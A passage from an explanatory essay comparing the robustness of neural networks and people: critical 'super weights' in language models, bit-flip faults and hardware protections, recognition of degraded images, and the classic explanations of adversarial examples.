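Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 5.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely options. Most of the remaining 35% accuracy came from multiple-choice tests, where a guess is often right. On one test with two options per question, the damaged model scored 60%.

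Yu and colleagues found such weights, which they call super weights, in every model family they list, usually one to three per model and never more than six. Further training to follow instructions didn't change the weights' positions in the models they checked.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical units instead of weights. They added noise to the input, ranked the units by how much they seemed to matter, and switched them off one by one until the model's perplexity rose sharply. Switching off between 3 and 10 units was enough to destroy a model's language ability. Switching off only some of the critical set did little harm, but switching off the whole set caused a sudden collapse.

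Three of their models had 70 billion weights or slightly more, and each scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after the damage. Before it, one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, had solved 96% of a set of multilingual arithmetic problems. At least one of the seven benchmarks, a set of science questions, normally offers four options per question, so even guessing would score above zero. The damaged models were presumably not producing answers that anyone could mark, so the zeros don't show that they had lost all their knowledge.

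Some large models contain small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them to process each word. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removing just three makes the model produce repetitive, uninformative text.

### How a single weight can matter so much

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. Each layer uses the list to calculate a correction, then adds the correction to the list. A path called a skip connection carries the old list past the layer. Within each layer, one stage expands the list into a longer one and the next compresses it to its original length. All the super weights that Yu and colleagues report are in the compressing stage, nearly always in an early layer.

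In Llama-7B, the super weight multiplies an already large number to produce an enormous one. This enormous number appears at the same place in the list for every prompt, and the skip connections carry it unchanged through the rest of the network. Deleting the super weight shrinks the enormous number by 75%.

The enormous number seems to hold down the probability of very common words and punctuation marks. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. But when Yu and colleagues deleted the weight and restored the enormous number by hand, average accuracy rose only from 35% to about 50%. The number accounts for less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in some other way.

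Part of the explanation may be attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier words when it handles a new one. The shares of attention have to add up to 100%, even when no earlier word is useful. In that case, many models put most of their attention on the first word as a harmless default, called an attention sink. In models with experts, *Unveiling Super Experts* traces the enormous numbers mainly to the few critical experts and reports that the attention sinks collapse without them. It is less clear whether the same is true of single weights in models of the older design.

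The models depend on having a large weight in the super weight's position, but its value doesn't have to be exact. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that a moderate increase slightly improved accuracy.

### Removing whole layers

The same models can keep working after far larger losses elsewhere. In 2024, Xin Men and colleagues deleted 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B, removing roughly 3 billion weights, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 55.0% to 52.2%. Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported in the same year that, with a little retraining afterwards, some models could lose up to half their layers before their accuracy on question-answering tests dropped sharply.

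Skip connections make this possible. If a layer is removed, the list passes to the next layer without that layer's correction, and if the correction was small, the input to later layers barely changes. But skip connections also carry the enormous number from an early layer through the whole network, which is partly why a few weights are indispensable.

The layer experiments are close to a best case and the super-weight experiments are close to a worst case, so neither shows what average damage does. Men and colleagues chose the layers whose removal changed the list least, which were mostly late ones, while the super weight that Yu and colleagues found in Llama 2 13B is near the start.

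### The chance of hitting a critical weight

Accidental damage hits weights regardless of their importance. If six of a model's 7 billion weights are critical, deleting one weight at random has a 6 in 7 billion chance of hitting a critical one, or slightly less than one in a billion. Heavier random damage is more dangerous, because deleting a random 1% of the weights has about a 6% chance of hitting at least one of the six.

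The fair comparison is with the worst small lesions in a human brain, such as the brainstem strokes that cause coma. The artificial network is still more fragile, because a stroke kills a great many cells, while Llama-7B fails when it loses one number. The nearest equivalent of that number in the brain is the strength of a synapse, and nobody knows of a single synapse that a person's speech depends on.

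That would be weak evidence by itself, because nobody can search a living brain synapse by synapse. But a typical synapse in the brain fails to respond to about half the spikes that reach it, so if a person's speech depended on one synapse, it would break down constantly. Brains have to learn with unreliable parts, which makes them less likely to depend on any single one. A language model's weights normally don't fail during training, so nothing penalises dependence on a single weight unless engineers add random failures, as dropout does.

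It is uncertain whether newer models depend less on single weights. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on Ceramic.ai's company website, Wesel (2025) tested several mixture-of-experts models. All had candidate super weights, but only one, a Qwen3 model, stopped writing coherent text when Wesel set them to zero. Its super weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts* had identified, so both results probably reflect the same weakness.

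Wesel suggests that most of these models avoid the problem because their training spreads work evenly among the experts. Qwen3's training enforces this balance less strictly, which lets experts specialise and may make some of them irreplaceable. He could not test this idea because it would have required training large models both ways.

The post's title overstates this evidence. Wesel tested only a handful of models, looked for critical weights in only one part of each, and used a shortened, 570-question version of a standard test. Models that survive the loss of one weight may still collapse when they lose several units, as the 70-billion-weight models did in Qin and colleagues' study.

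In Wesel's tests, the Qwen3 model wrote nonsense without its super weights, but it still scored above chance on multiple-choice questions when he ignored the text and compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The damage had destroyed the model's ability to write coherent answers but left some of its knowledge intact.

### When a weight changes instead of disappearing

Deletion is a mild kind of fault, because a weight of zero adds nothing to the calculation, whereas a corrupted weight can add something very large. In a common 16-bit format for weights, one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent e and ten give a fraction f, and the value is

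±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024).

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent e is 14 and the fraction f is 0. If the last bit of the fraction flips, the weight becomes about 0.50049, which is harmless. If the top bit of the exponent flips, e becomes 30 and the weight becomes 32,768. The same flip turns an unimportant weight of 0.01 into about 655. Von Neumann described this danger of positional notation. Because of it, almost any weight can become critical.

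The number format therefore affects robustness. Another common 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Models that store weights as 8-bit whole numbers are safer from bit flips because no flip can move a weight by more than half of its possible range.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured the effect of random bit flips in three language models with between 4 and 9 billion weights. In one experiment, they flipped one or two random bits of a single weight in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini as it began to process a question. The model's average accuracy over 13 tests was about 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two.

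A loss of 1.6 points from one wrong bit among billions is surprisingly large. Errors in the top exponent bit probably cause most of it. On one yes-or-no test, errors in that bit lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 63%, while errors in any other bit left it at 80% or more. One random flip in 16 hits the top bit. If each of those flips lowered accuracy by about 25 points and the others had no effect, the average loss would be 1.6 points for one flip and 3.1 for two, close to the 3.6 that Huang and colleagues measured for two.

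When Huang and colleagues corrupted the results of a calculation in an early or middle layer, accuracy hardly depended on which layer it was, because later layers partly corrected the error. Accuracy was lower when the error occurred in the last three or four layers, because few layers remained to correct it. The most sensitive part of a layer was the compressing stage, where the super weights are. They think that expanding the list dilutes an error and compressing it concentrates the error again.

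A model built from experts was less affected by corrupted weights, because most experts are idle at any moment and a fault in an idle expert has no effect. The exception was the router, which chooses the experts to use. An error there can send a word to the wrong experts, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so a random fault rarely hits it.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for rare, severe failures that an average can hide. They used OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights, most of which they stored as 8-bit numbers. They ran 500 trials, flipping each bit of those 8-bit weights with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 200,000 flips per trial. The model stayed close to normal in most trials, but its perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

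Liu and Chen then tested the flipped bits in some of the collapsed models separately. They found single bits that could cause a collapse on their own, even though the model could usually withstand hundreds of thousands of flips. In the cases they traced, these bits belonged to weights that multiply the same number in the model's internal list. That number can reach about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of its weights can do about 30 times as much damage as the same error in a neighbour's weight.

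A network of 125 million weights is very small by current standards, and real memory has far fewer errors than this, so the 5.2% can't be used to predict how a working system would perform. People can also corrupt weights on purpose, and targeted damage takes far fewer flips than random damage.

Based on this finding, Liu and Chen protect the models by mixing the oversized number with the others before the weights multiply it. They also change the weights so that the final result stays the same. If a value of 6 were spread evenly over 1,024 positions, each would hold about 0.19, so no weight would multiply a large number. With this protection, none of the models they tested collapsed in 1,000 trials of random flips. The extra computation made the models 5% to 14% slower at processing a prompt.

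### Checking the hardware

Most protection against flipped bits lies outside the network. Error-correcting memory commonly stores 8 extra bits with every 64 bits of data. Seven of them are check bits, each recording whether a particular group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. If one bit later flips, the groups that contain it no longer match their records, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the bit. Seven checks can produce 128 patterns, enough to give each of the 71 data and check bits its own pattern, with another for no error. The eighth extra bit lets the memory detect two flips but not repair them.

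This protection adds an eighth to the size of the memory, whereas keeping three copies and taking a vote would triple it. Like von Neumann's scheme, it assumes that faults are independent, and three or more flips in the same group of 64 can defeat it. Graphics processors run most large models, and Huang and colleagues point out that some of these chips lack full protection of this kind.

Error-correcting memory cannot help when the processor makes a mistake. Engineers call this silent data corruption when there is no sign of trouble. In 2021, engineers at Facebook described a processor that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of about 156. It handled many other calculations correctly, including 1.1 to the power of 52. The wrong answer made a program treat files as empty, and data went missing.

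A checksum can catch many such errors. Suppose a processor multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the weights 5 and 6. The correct results are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a fault changes the 39 to 47, the two totals no longer match. But if the weight 6 had already changed to 7 in memory, both totals would be 62 and the check would pass. This kind of checksum can therefore complement error-correcting memory but not replace it.

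Checking every multiplication takes time, so Huang and colleagues checked only the most sensitive 31% or so, which prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults. They also generated the first piece of each answer twice and started again if the two versions differed. This caught 82% of the harmful faults and lengthened the wait for the start of the answer by only 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the model's stored record of the question, which both versions used.

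### Restoring a copy

Faults are routine when thousands of processors train one model. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them from hardware, during a 54-day stretch of training on 16,384 graphics processors. That is about one every three hours, but only one per processor every six years. The processors work in step, so one failure can halt them all.

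Engineers cope by saving checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights and the training state. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine and resume from the latest checkpoint. With a failure every three hours and a checkpoint every 20 minutes, a failure typically destroys 10 minutes of work, about 5% of the total. Despite its failures, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. With ten times as many processors, there would be a failure every 18 minutes, and the run would reach its next checkpoint before failing only about a third of the time. Larger runs therefore need faster checkpoints or a way to continue without the broken part.

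Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a training system that drops a failed group of processors and continues with the rest, at about 97% of normal speed, until the group recovers. Hardware arranged this way degrades gracefully. The system also repeated any step whose result looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and about 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, or roughly one corrupted step in 6,700.

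Meta attributed only six of its 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, but that count excludes errors nobody noticed. An unnoticed error can enter the weights and then the next checkpoint, and engineers who restore that checkpoint will also restore the error.

A trained model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. At 16 bits per weight, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes. A hash, which is a short code calculated from the file, will almost certainly change if even one bit is wrong. A company can run the same model on many servers and send users elsewhere when one breaks. If the super weight in one copy of Llama-7B is corrupted, reloading the file repairs the model completely without retraining.

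Very large models are harder to restore. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) notes that storage and network speeds limit how fast engineers can move a model's weights, that checkpoints may themselves be corrupt, and that a model on a small device may have no clean copy within reach. When a clean copy is available, the method compares the internal activity of the two models to find the faulty layer, then replaces only the wrong weights. Without one, it slightly strengthens and weakens each layer's contribution and looks for a layer with an unusually large effect on the model's errors. Weakening that layer can recover some of the lost performance but doesn't restore the original weights.

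The brain repairs itself while it continues to work, and nobody has to find the fault first, but the repair can take months and is often incomplete. Because the brain has no backup copy to restore, a memory may be lost permanently when the tissue that stored it dies.

A language model in ordinary use can't do even this, because its weights stay fixed. It needs people or other programs to detect the damage, keep a clean copy of the weights and supply a working machine. Without this support a damaged model stays damaged, which leaves it worse off than an injured brain, but a model that has the support can recover within minutes even if it loses every weight.

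Restoring a model from its last checkpoint returns it to the state it was in when the checkpoint was saved and erases anything it has learned since.

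## Who sees better when the image is degraded, people or machines?

Deleted weights and flipped bits damage the system itself, whereas a blurred or noisy photograph degrades only its input. People can recognise a car through heavy rain or a friend in a grainy photograph. In 2018 they were much better than artificial networks at recognising degraded images. Networks have since caught up on many kinds of distortion, at least in accuracy.

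### A fair test

A fair test gives people and networks the same images and the same list of possible answers. It also distorts the images at several levels, because a single level can't show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) used a design that many later studies follow. People saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of random noise for another 200, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Random guessing would therefore be correct 6.25% of the time.

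The short viewing time was meant to make the comparison between people and the networks fair. The networks process an image in a single pass from the first layer to the last, whereas in the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones. The patch of noise limits this feedback.

Matching the answers is difficult because the networks had learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and more than a hundred of those categories are breeds of dog. Geirhos and colleagues added up a network's probabilities for all the breeds to get its probability for "dog". If a badly distorted picture led a network to give each of the 1,000 categories a probability of 0.1%, the total for dogs would be over 10%, more than for a category with only a few subdivisions, and the network's answer would be "dog". The group's later studies averaged the probabilities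 within each category instead, which would produce a 16-way tie in this example.

### Networks in 2018

The 2018 study collected 82,880 human answers on twelve kinds of distortion, usually from five or six people per kind, and compared them with the answers of three well-known networks. People and networks did about equally well when the experimenters removed or altered the colours. People were more accurate on all the other distortions, by a little for low contrast and by a lot for noise, blur and rotation.

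The networks also made strange errors. Under strong noise, the network ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture. People's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories, even when many were wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted images. A network trained on one kind of distortion did far better than people on that kind, so the networks' design had not been holding them back. But the training rarely helped with other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on the first scored close to chance on the second.

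Training on many distortions at once didn't solve the problem either. Two networks each learned to recognize eight kinds of image well, but scored only about 11% to 14% on a type of noise left out of their training. A network trained on that type scored over 70%. Like the forest with firebreaks only where sparks had already landed, these networks were robust to the disturbances in their training but fragile to others.

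### More training data

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2018 comparison with 52 networks and 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers. They kept the twelve distortions but showed the same images to several people, which the earlier study had not done. They also added five sets of images: sketches, edge drawings, black silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another.

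The best networks were now more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, blurred images and pictures with conflicting shape and surface. The amount of training data mattered more than the network's design. The table gives average results for six of the 52 networks, with a measure of how human-like their mistakes were.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on distorted images | Error consistency with people |
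|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ResNeXt-101 (SWSL) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |

These averages leave out undistorted images and any distortion level at which people scored below 20%. Excluding those levels makes sense for comparing mistakes, because people who are guessing have no pattern of errors to match. But it also removes the images people find hardest, where a machine's lead could be largest.

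Networks that were robust to one disturbance still weren't always robust to another. The study included networks trained to resist tiny changes that an attacker picks to cause errors. The stronger this training was, the worse they coped with ordinary distortions, and turning a picture on its side cut accuracy by 50%.

### Making the same mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency, which is how far two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If the observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong is

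c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If they actually agree in this sense on a share o of the images, their error consistency is

κ = (o − c)/(1 − c).

A score of 1 means the two observers are right and wrong on the same images, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts. Suppose each observer is right on 80% of images. By chance they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, the score is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and they are both wrong on 12% of images instead of 4%. The score doesn't depend on which wrong answer they give, so if one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, they still count as agreeing.

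In 2020, sixteen networks of standard design shared more errors with one another than people did. The consistency between their errors and people's was close to zero on two of the three sets of distorted images. By 2021 the most human-like network was CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text from the web, but its errors were still much less consistent with a person's than two people's errors are with each other. Noisy Student, the most accurate network, got nearly twice as many images right as AlexNet, a network from 2012, but its mistakes were hardly more human-like.

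The average combines image sets with different results. On the five sets where people were still ahead, more accurate networks made more humanlike errors, but on the other twelve they did not. Networks seem to have overtaken people on those twelve by using image features that people don't rely on.

Networks probably make similar errors because they learn from the same photographs. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and a network of a different design, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the same photographs restyled as paintings, scored 0.10. This fits the idea that networks learn whatever shortcuts work on their training images, though on silhouettes the difference was small (0.71 against 0.67).

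Higher error consistency with people, unlike higher accuracy, does not always make a machine more useful, because one observer can correct another's error only if it does not make the same error. If two observers are each wrong on 20% of images, they are both wrong on about 15% when their consistency is 0.68 and on about 8.5% when it is 0.28. A person may therefore be a better check on a network than another network trained on the same photographs, even if the second network is just as accurate as the person.

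### Matching images by difficulty

Averages over many distortions can also mislead because a distortion may be trivial at one strength and hopeless at another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 data on a common scale of difficulty for people. They first converted people's accuracies to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Then, for each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, they took the difference between people's scores on distorted and undistorted images and divided it by the usual spread of scores on undistorted images.

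Suppose people get 95% of undistorted images right, which is a log odds of 2.94, and their scores have a spread of 0.5. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 73%, a log odds of 0.99, scores (0.99 − 2.94)/0.5 = −3.9. On this scale, a level of blur can be as hard for people as a kind of warping, even though they look very different.

The conditions fell into four groups, from nearly as easy as undistorted images to unrecognisable. Xu and colleagues excluded the unrecognisable group from their comparison with machines because people were only guessing. In the two middle groups, models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like.

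The ranking of the other networks depended on how distorted the images were. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, erred more like people than vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. The transformers erred more like people when the distortion was severe. The convolutional networks' consistency with people fell almost to zero under severe blur and noise.

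No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. People also agreed less with each other when the distortions were severe, as their errors then depended more on the person and less on the image. The image-and-text models tested were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which date from 2021 and 2022, so their scores may not apply to the multimodal assistants of 2026.

### Which objects get confused

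Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, examined which wrong answers people and networks gave in the 2018 experiments. Observers often mistake one category for another more than the reverse. If an observer calls 8% of dogs birds but only 2% of birds dogs, the asymmetry for that pair is 0.06. People showed some asymmetry in 71% of possible category pairs, and networks in 54%. But where networks had an asymmetry, it averaged 0.141, more than three times the human figure of 0.042. Networks tended to give the same few wrong answers for many kinds of object, as ResNet-152 did with "bottle".

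Training on noise made the networks' asymmetries as weak as people's or weaker. But the asymmetries still covered only 50% to 58% of the pairs, so they weren't spread out the way people's were.

The count of asymmetric pairs is the less convincing half of this result. It includes even the smallest difference, so one slip of the mouse can make a pair count as asymmetric, and some of the human spread may come from such slips. The 2018 method of adding up probabilities could also have exaggerated the networks' preference for categories with many subdivisions. That exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because Caglar and colleagues found greater overall asymmetry in 15 newer networks, including vision transformers, than in people.

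*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) used the pattern of confusions to estimate how much information about the picture an observer's answers must carry to keep errors to a given level. For most of the 18 networks studied, this trade-off between information and error was steeper and changed more abruptly than it did for people. The difference remained when accuracy was similar. CLIP's accuracy, for example, was not significantly different from people's, but its trade-off was steeper and more abrupt. For vision transformers, the trade-off changed about as abruptly as it did for people.

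Caglar and colleagues describe the steeper networks as brittle, but they inferred the trade-off from errors instead of measuring it by increasing the distortion. How well the trade-off predicted the fall in accuracy depended on the kind of distortion, so a network with an abrupt trade-off won't necessarily lose accuracy suddenly as an image gets worse.

### Learning to see like an infant

People may cope well with poor images partly because they start life seeing badly. A newborn's vision is blurred, insensitive to faint contrasts and nearly colourless, and it takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gathered measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and used them to prepare training images for a network. Early in training, the images were blurred and greyish and lacked their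 fainter details. In one main version, each pass through the training images represented two months of life. The test images were sharp and in full colour, except where a test required distortion.

One test used pictures with conflicting shape and surface, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Adults go by shape about 96% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million images did so 34% of the time, and versions trained on the infant schedule did so 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how severe the early limits were. The 70% version was also slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the usual network (65.0% against 63.0%), but a version with a stronger preference for shape (83%) was 4.3 points less accurate.

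As Lu and colleagues increased the blur, the accuracy of the infant-trained network declined roughly in step with that of 20 people, while the ordinary network's fell sharply. This is weak evidence of robustness to new distortions, since blur was part of the training. A better test used 16 further degradations, including noise, rain, snow and heavy image compression. At high severity, the infant-trained network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on poor image quality. The networks were not compared with people on these 16, so the infant-trained network may still have been worse than people.

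The order of the images mattered as well as their quality. When the same levels of blur, contrast and colour appeared in a random order, the network relied less on shape. Limiting contrast had the largest effect. On its own, it raised the share of decisions based on shape to 73%, while limiting sharpness alone raised it to 41%.

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, got a smaller benefit from blur alone. They used only blurred images for the first fifth of training, then sharp images with some blurred ones mixed in so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned. This cut the error rate on corrupted images by up to 8.3% on one standard test and 4.4% on another. Neither test included the kind of blur used in training.

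Lu and colleagues also tested three multimodal assistants on shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes, which people recognise easily. The version of their network with the strongest preference for shape identified 36% of the shapes. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 21%, GPT-4o 15% and Llama 4 Scout 12%, even though the prompt told them to look for a hidden shape. These assistants came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The test also differs from recognising a degraded photograph, because the scene is clear and the viewer has to ignore it to see the shape.

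### Is the comparison fair?

The machines may have improved partly because their training data contained the distortions. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP's training data was unlikely to include many of their stranger images, such as those with conflicting shape and surface texture, but probably included plenty of greyscale and low-contrast photographs. If so, some of the progress since 2018 came from training on the kinds of distortion used in the tests, not from a better ability to handle new ones.

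*LAION-C* (2025) introduced new distortions that images from the web are unlikely to contain, and tested models and 19 university students on them. The best models matched or outperformed the best students. Prior training on the same distortions therefore can't explain all of the models' success.

People have had practice too, from a lifetime of rain, fog, dirty windows and poor light. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues replied that nobody had grown up with most of the distortions they tested, and that a person at a carnival can recognise things through a shower of confetti without having seen one before. This shows that people generalise, but not that they would with as little experience as the 2018 networks had.

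People and machines are also closer than they once were in how much they have seen. Someone who shifts their gaze three times a second for 16 hours a day gets about 63 million glimpses a year. The largest training set in the 2021 study drew on 940 million images, and a person would need about 15 years to get that many glimpses. The comparison is very rough because successive glimpses are usually of the same scene, while the photographs in a training set mostly show different ones. Lu's results suggest that the order and quality of the experience matter as well as the amount.

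The viewing time of 200 milliseconds handicaps people, who can normally look for as long as they like. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that people might have scored higher with more time, so their finding that machines had overtaken people on most distortions applies to a brief glance. The students in *LAION-C* had 2.5 seconds per image and a cash bonus for good performance, and the best models still matched them. It is therefore unlikely that machines are ahead only because people are rushed.

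Still images also take away a person's ordinary ability to move closer or wait for a better view. Movement helps to average out noise that changes from moment to moment, though not the effect of a dirty lens, which spoils every view. A machine with a video camera can use several views too, so still images handicap both people and machines, and experiments with photographs can't show which lose more.

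A second look can also happen inside the system, when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. *Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) describes networks that feed their provisional interpretation back to the input and process the image again, five times in all. On small versions of ImageNet photographs, these networks got 41.8% right, compared with 36.3% for similar networks without feedback. With the heaviest noise, the figures were 27.8% and 26.0%, so the advantage from feedback shrank from 5.5 points on clear images to 1.8 on the noisiest. The brain's feedback may work differently, and the study didn't compare either kind of network with people.

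## Why do tiny changes fool machines, and do they fool people?

Blur and noise degrade a picture in the same way whoever or whatever is viewing it, so tests that use them measure something close to average-case robustness. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that networks could also fail on clear photographs when a search chose changes too small for people to see. In a well-known example, a network recognised a panda but called the same picture a gibbon after an attack shifted the colour values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

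### Many small pushes in the same direction

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1, and a simple classifier multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds the results to get a score for "cat". Someone then changes every input by 1/255, which is one step on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale.

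If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the changes raise the score, and the total shift is 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. The chosen changes shift the score about 388 times as much as random ones of the same size, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

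Suppose the score is the log odds that the picture shows a cat. A classifier that is 95% sure then has a score of 2.94. Random changes that lower the score by the typical amount reduce its confidence to 94.9%, while changes chosen to lower the score reduce it to 5%. The classifier is therefore robust on average but fragile in the worst case. Averaging over many neurons has the same weakness when their noise is shared.

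Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable for this reason. A deep network is more than a single sum, but engineers favour designs that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues turned the idea into a fast attack. For each input, the attacker calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the network's error would grow if that input rose slightly. The attacker then shifts every input by the same small amount ε, up if the gradient is positive and down if it is negative. In symbols, the change is

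η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the network's error and ∇ₓJ is the list of gradients.

The attack made one network misread 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were a quarter of the range from black to white, so people could see them but could still read the digits easily. The weakness also appears outside deep networks. A simple linear classifier that told unaltered 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under the same attack.

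### Rival explanations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave a different explanation. Networks learn any pattern that helps them predict the right answer, including patterns that people can't see or don't use. Suppose most cat photographs in a collection contain a faint texture that no person would notice. A network that relies on this texture will do well on new photographs from the same source, but an attacker can fool it by adding the texture to a picture of a dog. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features.

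Another explanation is the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) analyzes for linear classifiers. An attacker can turn a score of s into −s by changing each input by 2|s| divided by the sum of the sizes of the weights. In the cat example that sum is 1,505, so a score of 2.94 flips when every input changes by 0.0039, just under 1/255. With ten times as many inputs and the same score, a tenth of the change would be enough. A picture can therefore lie very close to the boundary between two categories even though a random step would almost never cross it. Crossing the boundary is a mistake only if the picture still shows a cat, so the explanation also requires the classifier's boundary to be in the wrong place.

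Experiments have helped to separate these explanations. In the most telling one, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until a network misread them, labelled each with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network only on these pictures. The labels would look absurd to a person, with dogs marked as cats, but the new network did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the categories, which neither near-linearity nor geometry would suggest. When Ilyas and colleagues instead removed non-robust features from the training pictures, networks became less vulnerable but also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

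The linear explanation is wrong in its strictest form. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were strictly true, a picture and its altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the output bends more along the path to the altered picture than along a path in a random direction. A looser version may still be true, because an attack that assumes linearity still works, so the effects of the small changes must mostly add up despite the bends.

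Geometry can't be the full explanation either, because a network can become much more robust without any change in the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network throughout its training and taught it the right answers for the altered pictures, a method called adversarial training. This cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 90%, as we would expect from the linear argument.

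Non-robust features also explain why the same altered picture often fools networks of different designs, since different networks can learn the same patterns from similar data. But these features may not explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit a flaw in one network's weights rather than a useful pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are closely tied to features that people use, so they may be less foreign to human vision than they seem.

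These explanations are partly compatible. Having many inputs lets small changes add up, near-linearity makes the right changes easy to find, and the patterns in the training data influence which changes work.

### Do the same changes fool people?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave ten networks a stage that blurred the picture away from the centre, as the eye does. They then searched for changes that fooled all ten at once. In the main test, the changes were large enough for people to notice, but moved no colour value by more than 32 of 255 steps. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patches of noise, and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

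Any visible disturbance can make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested people on pictures with the pattern of changes added upside down. The flipped pattern changed the picture just as much but no longer lined up with it. It altered the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the upright pattern fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time. The table shows how many people did worse with the upright pattern.

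| Pictures | People tested | Worse than on unaltered pictures | Worse than with the flipped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
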